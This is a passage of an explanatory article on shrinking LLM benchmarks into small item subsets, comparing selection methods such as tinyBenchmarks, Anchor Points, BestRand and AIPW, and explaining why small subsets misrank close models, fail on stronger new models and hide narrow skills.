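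With 10 items, no method could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard (the paper's abstract gives 4) or 6.5 on GPQA. Most methods did far worse. On MMLU, the smallest gap that 10 items could reliably detect was 12.5 points when the *tinyBenchmarks* method chose them and 20 points when they were chosen at random. For two models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no 10-item subset ranked the better one higher more than 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

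Larger subsets narrowed both the detectable gap and the advantage of careful selection. These are the MDADs on MMLU-Pro, in points:

| Items | Random | tinyBenchmarks | Anchor Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The result for 100 random items matches what the comparison formula predicts for models that disagree on just over a quarter of the questions. At about 250 items, random sampling did roughly as well as the other methods on the three larger benchmarks, and all the MDADs were 2 points or less. The same was true of GPQA at 200 items, but those were nearly all of the 224 available, because items were drawn from only one half of each benchmark.

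Careful selection therefore helps most at sizes where close models can't be told apart anyway. Anchor Points, the best method for very small subsets, was the worst at 1,000 items. Yauney and colleagues suspect this is because its clusters vary so much in size. When they asked for 1,000 clusters on MMLU-Pro, 47% contained a single question and the largest tenth held half of all the questions, so a few chosen items had to represent many others. Adding source models helped little with any method, and running even slightly more items usually helped more.

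To check whether the subsets were tied to the particular questions they came from, the researchers also compared each subset's ranking with the ranking on the half of the benchmark they had set aside. When they chose subsets from a whole benchmark, the MDAD hardly changed on the three larger tests. It rose by around one point for most methods when they chose items separately within each MMLU-Pro subject.

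Whether an MDAD of 5 points is good enough depends on which models are being compared. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points, but 51% of the model pairs were no more than 5 points apart. Many of those pairs would still be ranked correctly, but not reliably. With 1,000 items, most methods reached an MDAD of 2 points, which was still too large to reliably rank the 21% of pairs that were at most 2 points apart.

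The best model in this group was easier to rank than one in the middle. Two-thirds of its comparisons involved gaps larger than the 25-item MDAD, compared with one-third for the middle model. This explains Perlitz and colleagues' earlier observation that small subsets often identify the top models correctly. It doesn't help when the leading models are within a point or two of each other, which is when their order is most disputed.

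### Why a few random subsets go badly wrong

A tester usually draws a subset once and then uses it for every model, so an unlucky draw affects all of them. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, worked out what this does to the errors. (Some of them also worked on the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?*)

If a subset happens to contain unusually easy questions, nearly every model scores too high on it. Ling and colleagues call the average error over all models, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, the common shift. The mean absolute error over the models can't be smaller than the size of this shift. Across random draws, the shift has a standard deviation of

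> *s* = *c* × *σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*M*)

Here *M* is the number of models, and *σ* is the standard deviation of one model's results across the items, which is 0.5 for a model that solves half of them. The factor *c* = √((*N* − *n*)/(*n*(*N* − 1))) combines the sample size with the finite-benchmark correction, and *ρ* is the average correlation between two models' results on the same items. The formula simplifies by assuming that *σ* is the same for every model and *ρ* is the same for every pair.

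Real models tend to fail on the same items, which Ling and colleagues attribute to shared base models, overlapping training data and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. This makes *ρ* positive, so the shift's standard deviation stays above *c* × *σ* × √*ρ* however many models take the test. If models succeeded and failed independently, *ρ* would be zero and the shift would shrink toward zero as more models took the test.

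Suppose 100 models each solve half of a very large benchmark, and all of them run the same 100 random items. The mean absolute error over all possible draws is 4 points, whatever the correlation between the models' results. If the results are unrelated, almost every draw gives an average error close to 4. If the correlation is 0.5, the most common average error is about 3 points, but *s* is about 3.6, so at least about one draw in twenty has an average error above 7. This is why random sampling does better than average in most trials but occasionally fails badly.

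Their remedy, BestRand, rejects unrepresentative random subsets. To choose *n* items, it first draws a random pool of 4*n* items and runs five existing models on the pool. It then draws 128 candidate subsets of *n* items from the pool and keeps the one on which the five models' scores come closest to their scores on the whole pool. A new model runs only that subset, and the percentage it gets right is the estimate. The search can remove only the random error that the five models share with the new one.

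Ling and colleagues tested this on 70 benchmarks: 44 with text, 16 with images and text, and 10 for agents. The table gives the mean absolute error, in points, when the subset keeps 2%, 10% or 50% of the items. ZipBench is an item response theory (IRT) method designed for cases with few source models.

| Method | Text, 2% | Text, 10% | Text, 50% | Agents, 2% | Agents, 10% | Agents, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
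| Anchor Points | 7.68 | 6.78 | 4.72 | 12.35 | 7.84 | 5.34 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 3.26 | 1.45 | 13.10 | 5.96 | 2.27 |
| ZipBench | 6.48 | 3.03 | 1.10 | 12.17 | 5.53 | 2.08 |
| Random | 7.37 | 3.17 | 1.05 | 13.32 | 5.48 | 1.82 |
| BestRand | 6.27 | 2.67 | 0.85 | 11.94 | 4.82 | 1.56 |

Results on benchmarks with images were close to those on text. With 10% of the items kept, the error was 2.94 points for random sampling and 2.61 for BestRand. Errors on agent benchmarks were much larger, mainly because several of these tests are small. A tenth of BFCL, a 5,106-item test of calling software functions, is about 510 items, and random sampling missed by 1.53 points. A tenth of tau-bench, in which agents use tools to serve a simulated customer, is 16 or 17 tasks, and the error was 8.62 points.

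The comparison puts methods that learn from earlier results at a disadvantage, because they had only five source models to learn from, while Maia Polo and colleagues used hundreds. In a separate test on 12 benchmarks with up to 1,000 source models, these methods improved, and BestRand was only comparable to the best of them. But five is a realistic number for a new and expensive agent benchmark, and in that case the table gives little reason to prefer a complicated method to a random draw. Choosing items by their text alone doesn't make up for a lack of past results. On the same 12 benchmarks, 10% subsets chosen by facility location missed the full score by 5.58 points on average, compared with 2.63 for random subsets.

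BestRand's main benefit is that it avoids the worst draws. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, random samples of 10% of the items had an average error of 3.52 points, with a standard deviation of 1.52 between draws. BestRand reduced these to 2.60 and 0.74. On GPQA it barely helped, cutting the average error from 4.68 to 4.53.

BestRand also barely improved rankings. With 10% of the text items, the average rank correlation with the full benchmark, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.903 for random sampling and 0.904 for BestRand. On agent tasks, the figures were 0.842 and 0.843. The theory explains this. A subset that is too easy raises both models' scores, so much of the shift cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. For two models that each solve half the items, the disagreement rate is (1 − *ρ*)/2, so they disagree on 25% of items when the correlation is 0.5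 and on 10% when it is 0.8. When models are more similar, an unrepresentative subset therefore does more damage to the scores, but the tester needs fewer items to rank two models separated by a given lead.

### How the favorable results fit in

The best-known claim for reduced benchmarks is much more optimistic. Maia Polo and colleagues found that 100 chosen MMLU items, combined with their IRT estimate, gave an average error of about 2 points. They used 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, three-quarters to build the subset and the rest to test it. The error for recent models was 1.9 points. When they split the models at random, the error stayed within 4 points for 98 of the 99 test models, and the exception was an extremely weak model. For the whole leaderboard, which has six tests and 29,000 items, 180 items gave an average error of about 2 points.

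This improves on random sampling, which would need 300 to 400 items to reach an average error of 2 points for a model that scores between 50% and 75%. But the 100 items may still misrank models that are 2 points apart. An average error of 2 points corresponds to a standard error of about 2.5. If the errors of two models are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 2.5, or about 3.5 points. A model with a true lead of 2 points would then come out ahead only 71% of the time, and 80% reliability would take a lead of 3 points. Shared errors would improve these figures somewhat. Yauney and colleagues found that 80% reliability took a lead of 3.7 points with 100 items chosen by the *tinyBenchmarks* method on the harder MMLU-Pro, so the two sets of results are compatible.

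*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a bolder claim. Its method, EssenceBench, discards near-duplicate items and then uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best subsets found so far. The paper reports cutting HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, from 10,000 items to 50. According to the abstract, 95% of models then stay within 5% of their original rank, but the detailed results put only 73.8% within 5% and 94.6% within 10%.

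A 10% tolerance is generous: in a ranking of 400 models, a model could move 40 places and its rank would still count as preserved. Only 26% of the models stayed within 1%, which would be four places in that ranking. With a subset of 400 items, a 25-fold reduction, every model stayed within 5%.

Random selection can achieve much of the 200-fold reduction without the genetic algorithm. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to convert subset scores into full scores for random subsets as well as their own, and kept the best random subset they found. With 50 HellaSwag items, the typical error (root mean square) was 2.57 points for random selection and 2.26 for EssenceBench. EssenceBench's advantage is clearer with more items and on other tests. With 200 items from the arithmetic test GSM8K, its error was 0.86 points, against 1.95 for random selection. These results depend on a large record of past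 models, from which the researchers had removed the weakest. When Ling and colleagues built EssenceBench subsets from only five models, the average error across 12 benchmarks was 8.06 points with 10% of the items kept, about three times that of random sampling.

With the same 50 HellaSwag items, EssenceBench put 93.2% of all pairs of models in the right order. A small subset can order most pairs correctly even if it can't separate close models, because most pairs on a large leaderboard are far apart. For example, if 100 models were spread evenly between 25% and 75%, only 17% of the 4,950 pairs would be within 5 points of each other. A subset that ordered those pairs at random and all the others correctly would still get about 91% of all pairs right. Its Kendall's tau, a common measure of rank correlation equal to the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of wrongly ordered ones,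 would be 0.83. Among the 32 models of equal size that Yauney and colleagues studied, 51% of pairs were within 5 points, so the same subset would order only about 75% of pairs correctly and its tau would fall to 0.49.

A buyer therefore can't judge a subset's usefulness by its rank correlation alone. Yauney and colleagues found a tau of 0.73 for 10 Anchor Points items on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 for 10 on GPQA, yet both subsets could detect gaps of about 6 points. The correlation was lower on GPQA because the models' scores were closer together, ranging from 21% to 45%, compared with 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard.

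A subset's average score error doesn't reliably indicate how well it ranks models. With 100 MMLU-Pro items, Anchor Points had larger score errors than random sampling but was better at ordering pairs of models with similar scores.

An average over many draws also doesn't show how far off a single draw can be. A published subset is one draw, so everyone who uses it gets the same common shift. Running it on new models won't reveal the shift, because their scores will be wrong in the same direction. When its makers check it against known full scores, they should look at the direction of the errors as well as their size, and draw again if most models score too high or most score too low.

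## Does a subset built on old models work for new ones?

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from tests in which the new models resembled the old ones. Researchers typically split a leaderboard at random, build the subset on one part and test it on the other, so nearly every model in the second part has a score close to those of some models in the first. A new leading model, by contrast, scores higher than any earlier model.

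### When the new model is the strongest yet

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters. They collected item-by-item results from more than 80 models on each of 19 benchmarks: seven from the Open LLM Leaderboard, six from a light version of HELM, five older tests of language understanding, and ImageNet, by far the largest with 50,000 pictures. Each of 11 methods estimated a target model's full score from its results on only 50 items.

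They split the models into source models and targets in two ways. One test used a random three-quarters of the models as sources and the rest as targets. The other used the weakest half as sources and the top 30% as targets. The table gives the average error, in points, for six of the methods.

| Method | Similar targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
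| Random sample, plain percentage | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When the target models resembled the source models, regression on a random sample cut the error by an average of 37%, and gp-IRT, the main *tinyBenchmarks* estimate, cut it by 30%. With stronger target models, the same regression was off by 13.6 points, about three times the error of the plain percentage. Using 200 items instead of 50 hardly helped, because the extra answers went into the same kind of faulty formula.

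Six of the 11 methods predict with linear formulas learned from the source models, and all six gave estimates that were off by more than 8 points on stronger target models. The three methods that rely on cluster weights or item response theory (IRT) did only slightly worse than random sampling. Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that still beat random sampling on average. Its error was smaller on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but by just 12.6% on average.

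Zhang and colleagues conclude that benchmark prediction "fails just when it is most needed" and that random sampling beats every method if it gets twice as many items. Their averages support the second claim for stronger targets, where estimates from 100 random items were off by 3.1 points and those from the best method with 50 items were off by 4.0. The averages don't support it for similar targets, where the error was 3.3 points with 100 random items and 2.9 with regression on 50. A lab that tests small variations on models it already knows can therefore use regression with about half as many items as random sampling would need, as long as it doesn't use the same formula on a model that outscores all earlier ones.

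### Why the predictions fail

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, 40 of which no source model has solved. Those 40 columns of the response matrix contain only zeros, so a regression can't learn from them how much a right answer should add to the estimated score, and ridge regression gives those items zero weight. A new model then solves 55 of the 60 easier items and 35 of the 40 hard ones, for a full score of 90%. The regression counts only the easier items and estimates roughly 55%, however many hard items the subset contains. The plain percentage correct on a random subset has no such ceiling and averages 90% over many draws.

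Clustering puts the 40 hard items in one group with one representative, because their columns are identical, so a single answer decides 40 points of the estimate. An IRT model can at least estimate the new model's ability as higher than that of any source model, which raises the predicted chance of success on every item. This probably explains why gp-IRT lost much less accuracy than the regressions.

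Zhang and colleagues also found that nearly all the methods made larger errors on target models that were less similar to the source models, even after allowing for very high and very low scores being easier to estimate. They measured similarity by how often a target model and the source models were both right or both wrong on the same item, compared with what their scores alone would produce. Two models that each score 80% agree on 68% of items by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (84 − 68)/(100 − 68) = 0.5. For regression on a random sample, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. This correlation is modest, so similarity explains only part of the error.

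Bowyer and colleagues separated the effect of a new model family from that of greater strength. Using 30 source models and a tenth of the items, they first removed one family, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, from the sources and tested on it. The average error of their own method, which picks informative items and applies kernel ridge regression, stayed at 1.5 points. When they drew the sources from the weakest half of all models and tested on the top 30%, the error rose to 10.5 points, compared with 3.1 for random sampling and 2.9 for AIPW.

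Bowyer and colleagues' method still missed by 7.6 points when they closed the gap between the two groups by drawing the sources from the bottom 70%, right up to the level of the weakest target. With sources from the weakest half, it also ranked strong models less accurately than random sampling, putting 76% of pairs in the right order compared with 88%. They recommend their method for tracking a model during training and for experiments away from the frontier, where the new models fall within the known range.

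These results are compatible with the 1.9-point error that Maia Polo and colleagues reported for recent models, because newer models aren't necessarily stronger and many new entries on a public leaderboard are variants of models already there.

### Correcting the prediction with real answers

AIPW starts from the new model's score on a random sample and uses predicted answers only to correct for a sample that is unusually easy or hard. The tester fits those predictions to the new model's own answers, whereas the other regressions use formulas fitted entirely to the source models.

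The name comes from work on missing data, where statisticians weight each observed answer by one divided by its propensity, the chance that it would be observed. In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance, so the weights are equal and only the correction, the "augmented" part, makes a difference.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and most source models solved 500 of them and failed the other 500. A random sample of 50 includes 30 of the easier items and 20 of the harder ones. The new model solves 29 of the 30 and 10 of the 20, or 78% of the sample. If it solves the remaining items at the same rates, about 97% and 50%, it will score 73.1% on them, which is 4.9 points lower than on the sample. Those 950 items make up 95% of the benchmark, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is 78 − 0.95 × 4.9, or 73.3%. This corrects for the sample having a larger share of easier items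 than the benchmark.

Now suppose the new model breaks the old pattern and solves 24 of the 30 easier items and 16 of the 20 harder ones. That is 80% of each group, so past difficulty doesn't help predict its answers. The method predicts 80% for every item, the correction is zero, and the estimate is the sample score of 80%, just as it would be with simple random sampling. A formula learned from the source models would still have applied the old pattern.

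The gain depends on how well the old models predict the new one's answers. If the sample is a small part of the benchmark, the variance of the error falls by at most the square of the correlation between predicted and actual results. A correlation of 0.7 therefore reduces the typical error by up to 29%, and one of 0.5 by up to 13%. These figures are close to the average reductions that Zhang and colleagues measured with 50 items for similar and stronger targets. With 200 items, the reduction for stronger targets was only 2.3%, partly because 200 items are a large share of the smaller benchmarks. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 pictures had a smaller average error than random sampling with 100, but random sampling was more accurate for the models least like the sources.

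### Relying less on old models

BestRand, which uses five existing models to reject unrepresentative random draws, relies on old results even less. Ling and colleagues tested it under shifts in score range, model family and time. Its average error was 1.69 points, compared with 1.95 for random sampling, 2.19 for ZipBench and 2.36 for *tinyBenchmarks*. That is 13% lower than random sampling; the 21.8% reduction in the paper's abstract is an average over the three competitors. When the existing models were weak and the new ones strong, BestRand's error was 1.74 points and random sampling's was 2.02. The methods that learn from past results did worse than random sampling under every shift.

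BestRand still works for new models because it uses the old models only to choose the subset. The new model's score is the percentage of items it gets right, so if the old models' answers don't help predict the new model's, the subset is in effect an ordinary random one. The choice of old models still matters somewhat, since Ling and colleagues got better results with five models spread across the score range than with five low-scoring ones.

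The method in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* relies more heavily on old data, but it can use incomplete records. On a collection of 16 tasks, its estimates were off by 7.0 points after one question per task, while the plain percentage from eight questions was off by 8.1. On 18 HELM tasks, it was more accurate than the plain percentage at one question but less accurate at eight, where it was off by 10.9 points and the plain percentage by 9.2. The proof that it needs fewer questions assumes that new and old models are random draws from the same population. A model that beats all its predecessors isn't such a draw, so the proof doesn't resolve Zhang and colleagues' objection. For frontier testing, the method's main benefit is that it may be cheaper to update, because testers can add whatever responses recent models have already produced. One public store that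 the paper uses has results for only 15% of its possible model-benchmark pairs.

### Item response theory with few models

IRT has a further problem with new models, because old models provide the least information about the items that matter most for a strong model. When an item's discrimination is 1, one model's answer provides at most 0.25 units of information about the item's difficulty, just as it does about the model's ability. Thirty models whose ability matches the item's difficulty provide 7.5, for a standard error of 0.37 units on the difficulty scale. If the item is three units too hard for all thirty, they provide only about 1.4, and the standard error is 0.86. An error that size can change a strong model's predicted chance of solving the item from 50% to 30% or 70%. These figures assume that the tester knows the thirty models' abilities exactly, and the errors are larger otherwise.

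Adding items doesn't fix this because, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* points out, the precision of an item's parameters depends mainly on how many different models have answered it. Jiang and colleagues studied the problem using simulated data with known true values. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks, generated response matrices under three IRT models, and tried to recover the parameters with four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions. The classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

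This is a warning about sparse or uneven data. IRT may still work for a benchmark with a long record of varied models. Jiang and colleagues recommend a check, which *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) applies to coding agents. The tester treats the fitted parameters as true, generates an artificial response matrix of the same size from them, and fits the IRT model again. If the second fit doesn't recover those parameters, the original estimates aren't reliable enough for choosing items. Jiang and colleagues found poor recovery with 30 models, the number of source models in Bowyer and colleagues' tests. The check can't show whether a future model will follow the same pattern, because the artificial data come from the fitted IRT model.

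### How often to rebuild, and what is left of the saving

Frequent updates can keep a subset useful if a tester needs only a ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* tested subsets on new models and new scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and memory). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, 51 agents joined the original 50 within three and a half months. Before predicting each new agent's result, the researcher chose the tasks again using all the agents submitted earlier. Across eight benchmarks, the best selection rule gave an average rank correlation of 0.90 with the full results. Score predictions explained 71% of the variation in full scores, compared with 90% in a test that ignored submission order.

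The ranking held up much better than in Bowyer and colleagues' test of stronger models, probably because the subset was never far out of date. A fixed subset would have become outdated, because the paper's preferred rule keeps tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents solved. As agents improve, more of them will solve those tasks, until the tasks no longer separate the best agents.

The paper recommends full runs when a subset is first built and after major jumps in capability, as well as to monitor drift. The tester should also run the full benchmark if a new model's subset score comes close to or passes that of the best source model. This is more sensible than a fixed schedule, because a month may bring twenty variants of known models or a single model that beats them all.

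Each full run reduces the saving. If the subset costs a fraction *f* of the full benchmark, and a share *r* of new models take the full benchmark as well (with the subset's items run only once), then

> share of the cost saved = (1 − *f*) × (1 − *r*)

| New models run in full | Saving if the subset costs 10% | Saving if it costs 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 45% |
| 1 in 5 | 72% | 40% |
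| 1 in 2 | 45% | 25% |

Nearly every record-breaking model triggers a full run, so an evaluator that tests only those models saves almost nothing by using the subset. A developer that tests hundreds of similar versions between major releases keeps nearly all of the saving.

The formula leaves out the cost of building the subset. Running one agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800, so full results for 30 source agents cost about $24,000. A subset that halves the cost of later tests saves $400 per agent, so recovering the $24,000 takes 60 agents. If the tester has to rebuild the subset before then, running every test in full would have been cheaper. BestRand needs only five existing agents. For a half-size subset, those five have to run the whole benchmark, which costs $4,000 and takes ten later agents to recover. For a one-tenth subset, each of the five runs 40% of the items,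 which adds up to two full runs.

Public records can make the first subset free to build, but updating it for the frontier requires results from the newest models, which are often the most expensive to run. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, the median run on GAIA, a test of general assistants, cost $140 and the most expensive cost $2,829.

On a large benchmark, a tester can check the score a subset predicts for a new model without a full run, by giving the model some extra items chosen at random. For a model that scores about 80%, the score on 200 random items has a standard error of 2.8 points, so it would usually reveal a prediction that is 10 points off and could be used in its place. A benchmark with 10,000 questions has enough items for this, but on an agent test with 89 tasks the only comparable check is a full run.

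## What does a subset hide when the overall score survives?

Suppose questions about drug interactions make up 2% of a benchmark. A random 100-item subset contains two of them on average, but 13% of such subsets contain none (0.98¹⁰⁰) and another 27% contain only one. If a new model's accuracy on these questions falls from 80% to 30% while its other results stay the same, its full score drops by one point (0.02 × 50). For a model scoring near 75%, the score on a 100-item subset has a standard error of 4.3 points, which is too large to reliably detect a one-point drop.

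Scoring the two drug questions separately hardly helps. A model with 80% accuracy on such questions fails at least one of them 36% of the time, and a model with 30% accuracy solves at least one 51% of the time. A full benchmark of 14,000 items would have 280 drug questions, enough to measure the skill to within about three points if someone scores them separately.

Choosing the items more carefully doesn't solve this, because most selection methods are designed to match the overall result. Suppose drug interactions make up 2% of the test, and accuracy on them has a standard deviation of 20 points across models and is unrelated to accuracy on the rest. A subset that measured everything else perfectly but left the skill out would still typically come within 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points of the full score. A method that minimizes the overall error therefore gains almost nothing by including items on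 the skill. If the published subset omits them, no model evaluated on it is tested on that skill.

If accuracy on drug interactions always rose and fell with the overall score, testers could infer it from that score, and the omission would be harmless. A subset therefore hides more when the parts of a benchmark or suite differ more in what they show about models.

### How much variety large suites have

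One way to measure this is to hide known scores and try to predict them from the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Developers report only some results for each model, so the table has 2,604 scores and is 23% full. Their program, BenchPress, fills the gaps with a method from recommender systems. After stretching the percentage scale near 0 and 100 and putting all benchmarks on a common scale, it models each score as

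> score = average level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂

*a*₁ and *a*₂ describe the model, *b*₁ and *b*₂ describe the benchmark, and the program looks for the values that best fit the known scores. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, the median prediction error was 4.6 points. In a separate test of how many factors to use, two gave the best predictions, and adding more made them worse.

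They also analyzed parts of the table that had no gaps, where two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those parts are small. The part with the most benchmarks covers 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways.

The stronger factor is general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The other factor separates long-document and coding tests from competition mathematics and web-search tasks.

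The paper's best-known result is that five benchmarks predict the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.93 points. The five are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. This figure understates the error because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five on the same table they tested them on, and counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 models, using five randomly chosen scores from each model and data from only those models released before it. The median error was 4.83 points.

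The stricter test also counted the known scores as errors of zero, which lowers the reported median. For a model with 30 published scores, five of them known, the reported median is only about the 40th percentile of the 25 real errors. With ten known scores, the reported error fell to 2.57 points, but for the same model that would be only the 25th percentile of the 20 real errors. A tester who skips benchmarks can therefore expect somewhat larger misses than these figures suggest.

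Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measured variety directly with a quantity they call effective dimensionality (ED). They break the differences between models into independent components, as in principal component analysis, and calculate each component's share of the total variation. Then

> ED = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

If one component accounts for everything, ED is 1. Two equal components give 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2, and an 80–20 split gives 1.47. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard averaged six benchmarks, so its ED could have been as high as 6, but across 4,576 models it was 1.7. Two of the six, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, ranked models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the ED by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, changed it by 0.30.

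Subject labels were a poor guide to variety. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, but the average correlation between models' scores in any two of them was 0.95. BFCL, the test of calling software functions, has 20 categories and an ED of 1.5. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 practical programming tasks under a single label, had an ED of 29, but that figure is inflated because right-or-wrong results add spurious components. When Sha and Zhao shuffled the results to see what chance alone would produce, only eight components stood out, which is still far more than BFCL's one. Only the first one or two of the eight were reproducible in random halves of the models.

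The variety didn't come from the topics. A hundred BigCodeBench tasks that all used the same software library had an ED of about 18, compared with about 19 for a hundred tasks spread over seven libraries. BenchPress similarly found that hiding all the other benchmarks in a category, such as mathematics, didn't measurably worsen predictions for the one that remained, but hiding the benchmarks most correlated with it did. A tester therefore can't tell from the names of a suite's parts which ones are safe to cut.

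Varied benchmarks also tend to be harder to shrink. Reproducing the full ranking closely (a Kendall's tau of at least 0.95) took 8% of the tasks in BFCL and 56% of those in BigCodeBench. Across eight benchmarks, the correlation between ED and the share of tasks needed was 0.64.

### What these measures leave out

The leftover differences between models can still matter when ED is low. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the largest component explains about 76% of the variation. The rest includes whatever separates models of equal general strength, which is often what a buyer wants to know. Small components have little effect on ED because the formula squares each share. A suite with one component at 98% and another at 2% has an ED of 1.04, so a weakness like the one in drug interactions would barely register.

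Even when two test scores are strongly correlated, predicting one from the other can produce large errors for individual models. Sha and Zhao treat simple function calls in Python, Java and JavaScript as tests of one skill, because models' scores on them have correlations of up to 0.84. At a correlation of 0.84, a linear prediction has a typical error of √(1 − 0.84²), or 54%, of the standard deviation of the scores being predicted. If models' Java scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, predicting them from Python scores would typically miss by about 11 points. An error of that size may be acceptable for ranking a hundred models, but a company that writes only Java would be better off running the Java tasks.

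Redundancy between benchmarks, like overlap between items, depends on which models were tested. Scores on two benchmarks can rise together because both test the same ability, or because developers have so far improved two separate abilities at once. Suppose every existing model's legal and medical scores are within 3 points of each other, so a tester drops the legal test. A developer then trains a model heavily on medical text, and it scores 90% on medicine and 60% on law. The tester would infer a legal score near 90% from the shortened suite, and could not have foreseen the error from the old results. Sha and Zhao acknowledge this ambiguity and advise repeating the analysis as new models appear.

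In Sha and Zhao's data, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning through long stories, had a correlation of about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 among 188 mostly well-known models. The full leaderboard includes both tiny and large models, and large models usually score higher on both tests, which hides any trade-off between the two. Size doesn't explain everything, because the correlation among the 188 models stayed negative when Sha and Zhao controlled for size. Someone choosing among well-known models of similar size might therefore have to accept weaker story reasoning to get better mathematics, even though the two scores tend to rise together across the full leaderboard.

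The strongest models were also more varied than those just below them. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by overall score and calculated the ED for 500 neighboring models at a time. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 at the top. They suggest that the leading developers train their models differently, some emphasizing reasoning and others knowledge or instruction following. Redundancy measured over a whole leaderboard overstates how much a tester can cut when comparing the best models.

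BenchPress has the same weakness. Its errors varied about fortyfold from model to model and were larger for models without a close match in the table. It predicted the newest third of models better when it learned from the middle third than from the oldest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say the two-factor pattern is a feature of their May 2026 table and may not last. They also say a predictable benchmark can still be needed, because running it can reveal where a model fails.

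They also built a warning system that estimates how reliable each prediction is. Among the fifth of predictions rated most reliable, the median error was only 1.83 points. The estimate depends on whether several prediction methods agree and on how many similar models and benchmarks are in the table. The system should flag models whose known scores look unusual, but it would probably miss a model with ordinary scores on the known benchmarks and a serious weakness on a skipped one.

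### What drops out of a subset

Within a single benchmark, a subset is most likely to misrepresent the items that resemble few others. Vivek and colleagues found this problem in their own method, Anchor Points. They ran the model Falcon-7B on 30 anchor points from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, and predicted its answers to the other 842 sentences. The predictions matched the model's real answers 92% of the time, so about 67 were wrong. They also noticed a small group of sentences in a sparse region that the anchors represented badly. The problem persisted across random seeds and with different numbers of anchors, so an unlucky draw was not the cause.

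This is likely because the method places anchors to minimize the total distance from all items to their nearest anchor. Suppose one more anchor could shorten the distance by 0.01 for each of 200 typical items, for a total gain of 2, or by 0.3 for each of five isolated items, for a total gain of 1.5. The method would place the anchor near the typical items, even though the isolated items are the ones that lack a good representative.

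Vivek and colleagues warn that leaving out minority data could harm rarer uses, such as low-resource languages (those with little training text), but they didn't measure this. Even random sampling can leave such data out. If a language supplies 1% of a benchmark's items, 37% of random 100-item subsets contain nothing in that language.

The same paper tested how well anchors predict a model's answers to individual items, rather than its total score. Across six language tests, predictions from ten anchors matched a model's answers on 80% of items on average, compared with 60% when using the average prediction of the source models. Using 100 anchors raised this only to 81%. Accuracy varied between models, with standard deviations of 11 to 20 percentage points, because the patterns learned from the source models didn't fit some of the others. A tester could add up such predictions to estimate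 a model's score on one kind of question, but the estimate would be least reliable for unusual models, which are also the most likely to have an unexpected weakness.

Small subsets of MMLU can omit entire subjects. In *EffiEval*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) checked two published subsets of about 100 items each. The *tinyBenchmarks* subset covered 46 of the 57 subjects, and the metabench subset covered 37. Small size accounts for much of this loss. If all the subjects were equally large, a random draw of 100 questions would cover about 47 of them on average. Because some subjects are much larger than others, the real average is lower.

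Other methods change the mix of subjects without dropping any. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, remove questions with similar text. They link any two questions whose embeddings are closer than a chosen distance. A solver then looks for the largest set of questions with no links between them, called a maximum independent set. If three algebra questions all link to one another and a genetics question links to none, the method keeps one algebra question and the genetics question.

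The method kept 281 of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Subjects with many similar questions shrank the most. The counts below were calculated from the percentages in the paper. The last column is the standard error of a subject score for a model that would get 75% of such questions right.

| Subject | Questions before | Questions after | Share kept | Standard error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 125 | 18 | 14% | 10 points |
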